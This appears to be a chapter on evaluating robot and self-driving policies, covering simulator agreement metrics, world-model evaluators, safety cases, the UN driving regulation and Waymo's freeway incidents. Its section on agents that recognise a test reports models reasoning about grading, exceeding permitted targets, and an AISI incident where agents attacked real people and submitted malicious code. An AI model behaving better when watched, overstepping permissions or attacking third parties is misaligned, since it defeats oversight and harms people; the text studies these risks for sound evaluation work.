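### Scores, rankings and kinds of failure

A substitute for real-world testing can match reality in its absolute scores, in its ranking of policies or in the kinds of failure it produces. A company deciding whether a robot is good enough to deploy needs accurate scores. A team choosing between two versions needs only the right ranking, which stays correct even if every version scores 20 points too high. Engineers deciding what to repair need the simulated robot to fail for the same reasons as the real one, even if it fails more often.

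Researchers usually measure agreement with three numbers. Let $S_i$ be the simulated success rate of policy $i$ and $R_i$ its real one. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

It reaches 1 on any rising line, so a simulator that halves every real success rate still gets a perfect correlation. The Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages over the $N$ policies:

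$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Suppose the warehouse developers test four versions of their robot, with these invented results:

| Version | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| W | 12% | 10% |
| X | 22% | 20% |
| Y | 88% | 70% |
| Z | 84% | 90% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.97, mainly because the simulator separates the two good versions from the two bad ones. The rank correlation is 0.80 and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.10. But a developer who relies on the simulator to choose a version will deploy Y, which fails three times as often as Z.

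If the simulator had swapped W and X instead, the rank correlation would still be 0.80 and the MMRV would be 0.05, but the mistake would do no harm because nobody would deploy either version. Developers should therefore also report how much real success they lose by picking the version that scores best in simulation. That loss is 20 points in the table and would be zero if only W and X had been swapped.

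### Recorded logs against closed-loop driving

Open-loop tests on recorded drives are fast and easy to reproduce. The traditional measure is the distance between the policy's planned path and the path the human driver took. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared this distance and a newer log-based score with closed-loop results published by other researchers.

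The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short simulated routes where other road users react to the car. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle.

For seven driving methods, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path distance and driving score. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, since a smaller distance is supposed to mean better driving. The figures in their table give only −0.14, and leaving out the method with the lowest driving score makes the correlation positive (0.37). Path distance was therefore nearly useless for predicting driving score here. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also conclude that such distances alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

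The newer score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks four seconds of planned driving against recorded traffic:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for causing no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. A violation of either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms measure the time margin before a possible collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C). Eight methods had results on both benchmarks:

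| Method | NAVSIM score (log) | Driving score (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The NAVSIM score's rank correlation is 0.90, a large improvement on path distance. The three pairs of methods it puts in the wrong order are all among its top five, where the rank correlation is only 0.6. This matters because a developer is more likely to be choosing between leading methods than between the best and the worst.

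Wang and colleagues suggest several causes for the remaining disagreement. A deviation that hardly matters over four seconds can compound over a whole route, for example when a slightly slow car misses a green light, waits through the red and runs out of time. Recorded traffic also doesn't react, so cutting in front of another car can look safe, whereas in closed loop that car might brake or swerve. A very cautious policy avoids every recorded vehicle but may get stuck when it has to find a gap in traffic that reacts.

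Their main example is SafeDrive, which scored best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a time margin, but came fifth in closed-loop testing. They blame penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because the scoring protocol they say they used for these eight methods reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Hydra-NeXt scored 73.9 under that protocol and 65.9 under a stricter one, so the choice of protocol alone can change a method's score by more than the gap between Hydra-NeXt and SafeDrive.

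The correlation is also very uncertain because it comes from only eight data points. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.98. The methods differ in their sensors, networks and training data, and the driving score of a single method varies by about 5 points between runs. Bench2Drive is itself a simulator, so the 0.90 is a correlation between two substitutes for road driving and doesn't measure how well either predicts performance on a road.

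Open-loop error may be more useful within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as developers added data and computing power, though the relationship did not hold across different designs. A similar relationship also failed to hold across different kinds of policy on Cowling's robot arm.

### Physics simulators against real robot arms

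With robot arms, researchers can run the same policies in simulation and on hardware. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real arm. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks and tested five policies, three from the π family and two versions of GR00T, under four kinds of change. These are the rank correlations with the real results:

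| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Object to handle | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real arm when the wording changed, but did no better than chance when the appearance changed. Under the appearance changes, it ranked π0-FAST second, although that policy came last on the real arm. A simulator that is valid for one kind of test may therefore mislead on another, so developers have to check each kind separately.

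The researchers also compared which changes did the most damage. For each policy, they set the least harmful change to 0 and the most harmful to 1, then averaged over the policies:

| What changed | Real arm | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Object to handle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

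VLA-Arena would have led an engineer to work on layouts first, but unfamiliar objects caused the greatest losses on the real arm. REALM's ranking of the four changes matched the ranking on the real arm.

Light training on simulated demonstrations brought REALM's results closer to real-world results, raising the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. This was probably because unfamiliarity with the simulator's images no longer made the policies fail. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training. The researchers chose the best number using the same real results they used to measure agreement, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Developers who add this training are also testing a slightly different policy from the one they trained for the robot.

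Building an accurate simulator by hand takes a long time. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs a simulated scene from a single video of the real one. The system estimates each object's shape and position, and uses a vision-language model to guess properties such as mass and friction. Across seven tasks, the average Pearson correlation between simulated and real success was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018.

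An earlier system, PolaRiS, had a correlation more than 0.59 lower in the same comparison. PolaRiS works better if developers first train the policies briefly on its simulated data, which Ranawaka and colleagues did not do for either system. The comparison is therefore fair for developers who want to test a policy unchanged, but it doesn't show PolaRiS at its best.

### Learned world models against real results

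A learned world model can be used to test a policy without anyone building the scene. But the policy responds to generated images, and errors in them can accumulate during a rollout. For example, an object may disappear halfway through.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied what makes a video world model good at evaluating robot policies. They analysed seven models and 324,000 short generated segments, which they chained into full rollouts of 20 to 30 segments. People graded each rollout from 0 to 3. A blurry rollout with the same outcome as the real one got a 2, and a sharp one with the wrong outcome got a 1. The best evaluators were the models that followed the robot's actions accurately over a long rollout, and realistic images mattered less.

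The highest published agreement comes from Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*. They ran eight policies inside their world model for 4,186 rollouts, starting from the first camera images of real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories run policies on the same type of robot. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. The rollouts took about 100 hours of computing on one high-end processor.

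A vision-language model scored the generated videos from 0 to 5, and such models make scoring errors of their own. When the videos were scored only as success or failure, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. Jeon and colleagues think partial scores help because they credit a policy for what it achieved before the world model made a mistake.

An evaluator's scores can correlate highly with real results and still be far off. *BWM* (2026) tested one policy on six real tasks, where it succeeded in 51% of trials. Four world-model evaluators predicted success rates between 78% and 93%. One of these, a version of BWM built only from successful attempts, predicted 87%. Adding failed attempts lowered its prediction to 59%. A model trained only on successes has little basis for generating failures, such as a ball missing the box, so any world model that learns mainly from expert demonstrations is likely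 to overestimate success.

Even the 59% makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because errors on different tasks partly cancelled out. The average error per task was 15 percentage points. For folding a towel, the predicted rate was 88% and the real rate was 64%.

The same paper shows how much a correlation depends on what researchers compare. Ctrl-World, a rival model, had a correlation of 0.986 with a physics simulator across five versions of one policy, trained on 10% to 100% of the data. These versions probably differed a lot in skill, which makes them easy to rank. A retrained Ctrl-World had a correlation of 0.19 across the six real tasks, with a single policy.

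### How much evidence the correlations contain

| Comparison | Basis of each correlation | Real trials under shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM and Bench2Drive | 8 driving methods | None, as both are substitutes |
| VLA-Arena, SIMPLER, REALM | 5 policies | Four kinds of change, 5 rollouts per policy and task |
| SimFoundry | 5 policies on four tasks, 3 on three harder ones | None reported for the correlations |
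| RoboWorld | 8 policies | None in its extreme environments |
| BWM on the real robot | 6 tasks, one policy | None reported |

With so few policies, high correlations can arise by chance. If a simulator ordered five policies at random, the rank correlation would be 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. With three policies and unrelated scores, the Pearson correlation would exceed 0.9 about one time in seven. Agreement over several tasks makes chance a less likely explanation, but the tasks are not independent evidence because the same policies appear in each.

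The real results are uncertain too. In the comparison of three simulators, each policy had about 45 real rollouts per kind of change, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Some apparent errors in the simulators' rankings may therefore be errors in the ranking from real rollouts.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and a nuclear facility. The scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and they take this as a sign that the method could test policies before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard scores come from ordinary settings, and nobody ran the robots in a real mine. The result shows only that the world model ranked the policies much as before, which would also happen if it failed to simulate whatever makes a mine difficult.

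These comparisons don't cover rare failures. Checking a simulated failure rate of one in 1,000 would take thousands of real trials, about as many as measuring the real rate directly. Developers can check the causes of rare failures one at a time, for example by measuring how far the real robot skids on a wet floor and comparing that with the distance in the simulator.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

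Developers do not have to choose between trusting a simulator and ignoring it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. The developers draw $n$ scenarios at random, run each both in reality and in simulation, and run another $N$ scenarios in simulation only. If $Y_i$ is the real result and $f_i$ the simulated one, a simple version of the estimate is

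$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{simulation only}} f_i}_{\text{simulated average}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in 92% of 2,000 simulated deliveries. In 60 deliveries run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 54 times in simulation (90%) and 48 times in reality (80%). Subtracting this 10-point gap from 92% gives an estimated real success rate of 82%.

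The method saves real trials only if simulation and reality tend to agree about individual scenarios. These two invented simulators are equally optimistic on average:

| Result of 60 paired deliveries | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 48 | 43 |
| Failure in both | 6 | 1 |
| Success only in simulation | 6 | 11 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 5 |
| Variance of $Y_i - f_i$ | 0.09 | 0.26 |

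The variance of the real results alone is 0.16. With simulator 1, the corrected estimate is about as precise as 100 real deliveries without a simulator. With simulator 2, it is less precise than the 60 real deliveries on their own. A constant bias does no harm, because the correction removes it. The simulator helps when

$$\text{Var}(Y-f) < \text{Var}(Y) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\,\sigma_Y}$$

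where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired results and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of the simulated and real results. If the two vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. This is a correlation between scenarios for one policy, so a simulator that ranks policies perfectly can still fail the condition.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using graded scores and 60 paired results at a time. For a policy trained only to move a tomato, the paired correlation was 0.72, and SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally narrow interval. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%.

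The researchers then left out one of π0's four starting positions, which was hard both in simulation and in reality. The correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position was harder, but it did not predict which objects would cause trouble in the other three. Developers should measure the paired correlation on a small sample before they run thousands of simulations.

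SureSim's interval is valid for any number of trials, however poor the simulator, because its statistical method doesn't rely on large samples. Running more simulations narrows the interval only until the uncertainty in the correction dominates. The guarantee assumes that the paired and simulated scenarios come from the same distribution, which was only approximately true in the experiments because the extra simulated objects came from an online library, not the real collection. If the simulator never produces a certain rare failure, only the real trials can reveal it, so 60 pairs are about as likely to do so as 60 ordinary trials.

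### Agents that recognise a test

Some policies are language-model agents that run commands, edit files or send messages. Such an agent may detect that it is being tested and act differently than it would in real use. Extra rollouts don't correct for this, because the agent can detect the test in those too.

OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story. It considers metagaming harmless in itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring. OpenAI also warns that during training a model may stop putting such reasoning into words, so evaluators cannot assume that an agent mistook a test for real use just because it never mentioned being tested.

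One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh such a result together with the findings on evaluation awareness. In a test with a planted shortcut, for example, GPT-6 Astra never tried to use the shortcut, but in about half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded.

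The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether coding agents follow their intended goals and found no confirmed sabotage by four models (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). But AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project.

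The model may have attacked because it thought everything was part of the test and nobody could be hurt. In an investigation published in October 2026, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, which counts against this explanation unless the model disbelieved the statement. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. We can't tell from the lower attack rate alone whether they have better aims or behave better when they suspect a test.

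Evaluators can greatly underestimate an agent's failure rate if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it oversteps its permissions in 1% of all test runs, it does so in 5% of the runs it does not recognise, and 5% is the better prediction for deployment. If evaluators see no failures in 500 runs, only the 100 or so unrecognised runs are informative about deployment. The 3/n rule then puts the upper limit on the deployment failure rate at 3%, rather than the 0.6% it would give for all 500 runs. If the agent recognises every test, clean runs set no limit on that rate, however many there are.

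Evaluators can add or remove one clue at a time, as AISI did, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They can also run paired trials by replaying a random sample of tasks from supervised real use in the test environment and comparing what the agent did in each setting. A consistent difference would show that the test results do not carry over to real use. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they do, because the agent may also notice the supervision, and rare misbehaviour may not occur in either setting.

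## From test results to a decision to deploy

A full evaluation produces many separate results, such as a success rate in new layouts, a loss under each perturbation, a few failures found by a search and an estimate of how much the simulator overstates performance. Developers then have to decide whether to deploy the policy, and under which conditions. Averaging the results into one score is a poor way to decide, because a policy can gain more points on easy deliveries than it loses by becoming dangerous in a rare situation.

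### Operating conditions and thresholds

Developers should begin by writing down the conditions in which they claim the policy works. For the warehouse robot, they might claim the eight known sites with dry floors, including days when workers have closed an aisle for repairs. They then list the hazards that can arise in these conditions and set a limit for each. One way to set it is to work back from the harm that the company is prepared to accept:

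$$\theta = \frac{A}{N\,h}$$

Here $\theta$ is the highest acceptable failure rate per encounter with the hazard, $A$ the accepted number of injuries a year, $N$ the number of encounters a year and $h$ the probability that one failure injures someone. Suppose the robot makes 500 deliveries a day and meets a closed aisle in 1% of them, or about 1,825 times a year. If one in 100 entries into a closed aisle injures a worker, and the company accepts at most one injury in ten years, the threshold is 0.1 / (1,825 × 0.01), so the robot may enter at most about 0.5% of the closed aisles it meets.

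Developers should fix these thresholds before testing. Otherwise, a team that has just measured a failure rate of 0.7% will easily find reasons why 1% is acceptable. And because a small sample can look good by luck, the threshold should apply to the confidence limit instead of the measured rate. These are invented results for the robot:

| Requirement | Threshold | Result | 95% limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
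| Delivers the right parcel intact | At least 90% of deliveries | 2,880 of 3,000 | 95.4% | Pass |
| Does not pass a person at full speed | At most 0.1% of close encounters | 0 of 4,000 | 0.07% | Pass |
| Does not enter a closed aisle | At most 0.5% of closed aisles | 4 of 600 | 1.5% | Fail |

The company should not deploy this robot under the claimed conditions, however good its delivery rate. The failures in closed aisles correspond to about one delivery in 15,000, which barely affects the average, but at 500 deliveries a day the robot would enter a closed aisle about once a month. With only 600 scenarios, the robot would have missed the threshold if it had failed even once.

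If a policy fails to meet a threshold, developers can repair the policy and test it again on new scenarios. They can also narrow the claim by excluding days with closed aisles, but only if something reliably keeps the robot out of service on those days, such as a lock that the repair crew operates.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) lists three components: claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and tests, and the reasoning that connects them. The writer divides each large claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each of them.

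Suppose the developers repair the warehouse robot, and it then enters none of 1,000 new simulated closed aisles. Part of their safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Question the reasoning has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot enters at most 0.5% of simulated closed aisles | No entries in 1,000 scenarios | Do these closures resemble the ones that workers set up? |
| The success checker notices every entry | Staged entries, and human review of random recordings | Did the review include this version of the policy? |
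| The simulated rate applies to real aisles | 60 deliveries run both in simulation and in reality | How can 60 deliveries support a claim about a 0.5% rate? |

The last question has no good answer, since 60 deliveries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 5%. The developers need other evidence for that claim, such as measurements of how far away the real robot detects a barrier under different lighting. A list of test results would not have revealed the problem, because each result is fine by itself. In a report on self-driving vehicles, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) likewise asks for a description of how the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claims.

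The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to deploy the system. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case can become a documentation exercise in which only the manufacturer decides whether its system is safe enough.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task themselves. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), approval is based on a safety case. The manufacturer has to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human and creates no unreasonable risk.

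The regulation sets no numerical limits on failures. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, quotes general requirements, such as the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer must also describe the system's operating conditions, including the area, types of road, weather, lighting and other road users.

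**Scenario tests.** A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers approval by national authorities. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the regulation's main paragraphs. Tests must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures of the system's parts. Manufacturers must explain how they chose the scenarios, including those at the edge of the operating conditions, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to judge coverage. An authority can reject a safety case if the tests do not reasonably cover foreseeable conditions.

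**Track and road tests.** Manufacturers must combine simulation with tests on closed tracks and real roads, and assessors judge the combined coverage. The paragraphs Foretellix quotes include real-world testing, so its conclusion that miles driven are not evidence goes further than they do. Authorities can also run their own tests to confirm the results. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, allows them to choose scenarios inside, at the boundary of, or outside the claimed operating conditions.

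Test environments must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. This documentation matters because, as shown earlier, a simulator can be valid for one kind of change and misleading for another.

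Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after approval, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. They must also use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. Vehicles must record data that investigators can retrieve.

The regulation takes effect through two international agreements. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency, explains that each country that has signed the 1998 agreement on global vehicle rules is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. The global regulation therefore does not change US law by itself. Regulation No. 185 falls under the other agreement, from 1958. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the text on 30 July 2026, and it will enter into force after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. It will not apply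 in countries that object or opt out.

Consumer Reports and the industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that the draft compares systems with a competent and careful driver without specifying how to measure whether a system meets that standard. The Alliance added that manufacturers could face open-ended testing because no threshold defines when validation is sufficient. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would choose the method and should explain how they apply the standard.

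This flexibility is useful because one number could hardly suit both a slow shuttle and a freeway taxi. But it means manufacturers propose their own targets, so the protection those targets offer depends on how critically the authority examines them. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, while the Alliance doubts that outside reviewers can make such judgements less subjective. Outside reviewers can't remove the subjectivity, but they have less reason than the manufacturer to resolve every doubt in favour of deployment.

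### Waymo's crash record and the freeway closures

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows that a driving policy can perform well on average and still pose a serious hazard. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the company's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

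In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also cites the 82% figure and notes that the company's record did not prevent the ban.

Both can be true because they measure different things. The construction-zone incidents on 5 November involved no injuries or collisions, so an analysis of injury crashes would not count them even if it covered that month. A car that drives at speed through an area where people may be working is dangerous even if no one is in its path that day.

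The average also combines very different kinds of driving. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small part of the 270 million miles. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that human drivers would have had 2% of their injury crashes on those freeway miles. If Waymo's cars had twice as many injury crashes as humans there and 86% fewer elsewhere, they would still have had 82% fewer overall (0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.14 ≈ 0.18). The cars could therefore have a serious problem on freeways even though the overall figure is good.

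The crash analysis suggests that Waymo's tests, whatever they contain, are good at screening out policies that often injure people in ordinary driving. It provides little evidence about how the cars handle closed freeway lanes. To measure that risk, evaluators would have to divide the number of incursions by the number of closures the cars encountered. Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated", but evaluators can't tell from the number of incidents or miles whether the cars handle closures reliably.

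The November incidents point to a weakness in how Waymo tested this hazard, because the company already knew about it. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when freeway rides began, a Waymo engineering director said construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo paused the rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and its recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions. Waymo resumed the rides in July, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite the corrective actions.

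The published reports do not show what went wrong in testing. The scenarios may have resembled the May closures too closely, the threshold may have been too lenient, or the simulator may have failed to reproduce the conditions that the cars handled badly. A developer who checks only that the tests include construction zones would miss all three problems.

Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven cars drove into closed lanes on 18 May. Seven incursions in one place show that a single unusual closure can endanger workers repeatedly until someone intervenes. But because cars that run the same software can make the same mistake one after another, these incursions are not independent evidence of how often closures cause trouble.

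The California order applied the principle of separate thresholds, although it gave no number. The state let Waymo's city service continue and withdrew permission only for freeways. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. More safe miles on city streets would not show this.

### Keeping the test suite up to date

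After an incident, developers should add a family of related scenarios to the test suite. Replaying one freeway closure can show only whether an update handles that closure, and the next one will have different cones, lighting and traffic. Replaying the sensor recording is an even weaker test because it is open-loop, meaning the policy's actions don't affect what it sees next.

For the closures, testers could create 120 scenarios by combining five spacings of cones, four kinds of lighting, three levels of traffic, and scenes with and without visible workers. They could add variations based on the two possible causes given in Waymo's recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker: the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or they failed to recognise the construction zone. Testers can examine the first by placing a slow truck beside the closure, so that the car has a reason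 to swerve into it, and the second by hiding or moving some of the cones.

The family also needs scenarios in which the cones stand on the shoulder and the lane is open. A policy that stops for every cone would pass all the closure tests, but stopping in an open freeway lane can cause a crash. Developers can use part of the family for the repair, while evaluators hold back whole road layouts for the test.

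Scenarios the policy has failed should stay in the suite as regression tests, which developers rerun after every update to check that old faults have not come back. Retraining can change all of a neural network's weights, so an update meant for construction zones could affect how a car responds to a school bus. If the policy or its surroundings vary by chance, one clean rerun is weak evidence, because a policy that still fails 10% of the time will pass a single rerun nine times out of ten. It takes 29 clean reruns to be 95% confident that the failure rate in that scenario is below 10%.

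Developers also have reasons to test again when the software has not changed. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) points out that sensors wear and that regulations and usage change during a vehicle's life. For example, developers can measure the blur in a worn camera from the fleet and repeat the tests with that amount of blur.

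Held-out scenarios also become a weaker test as information about them leaks into the design. Developers should record every use of the held-out set and replace it once it has influenced their choices. They can then move the old scenarios into the regression suite and inspect them freely.

Running a policy on both the old and new sets shows how much tuning has inflated the score. If the warehouse robot succeeds in 96% of the old scenarios and 91% of new ones from the same generator, and chance does not explain the difference, the old score was about 5 points too high. Developers should also run the previous version on the new set. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a lower score means the robot got worse or the new scenarios are harder.

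### Objection: thresholds invite tuning to the test

Once developers know the threshold, they will work to meet it, and a policy can get better at a test without getting safer. If the test counts only entries into closed lanes, a car can pass by refusing to drive near cones. Developers can also pass by chance if they keep submitting policies. A policy whose true failure rate is exactly at the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If a team submits ten such policies, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

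But if thresholds were secret, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the accepted risk is reasonable, or to notice if a company relaxed a limit after a bad result. Developers also need to know what they must achieve, as the Alliance's complaint about open-ended testing shows. And tuning does no harm when the test measures the right thing. A threshold has served its purpose if developers keep working until their cars enter almost no closures in scenarios they have never seen.

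The better solution is to publish the thresholds, scoring rules and range of conditions, but keep the individual scenarios secret until the test is over. In human driving tests, similarly, learners know the standard but the examiner chooses the route. Evaluators can pair limits on opposite errors, such as entering closed lanes and stopping in open ones. They should also publish the number of attempts and require stronger evidence as that number grows. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among ten attempts would require 99.5% confidence for each. An attempt with no failures would then need about 1,060 scenarios, rather than about 600, to meet a 0.5% limit.
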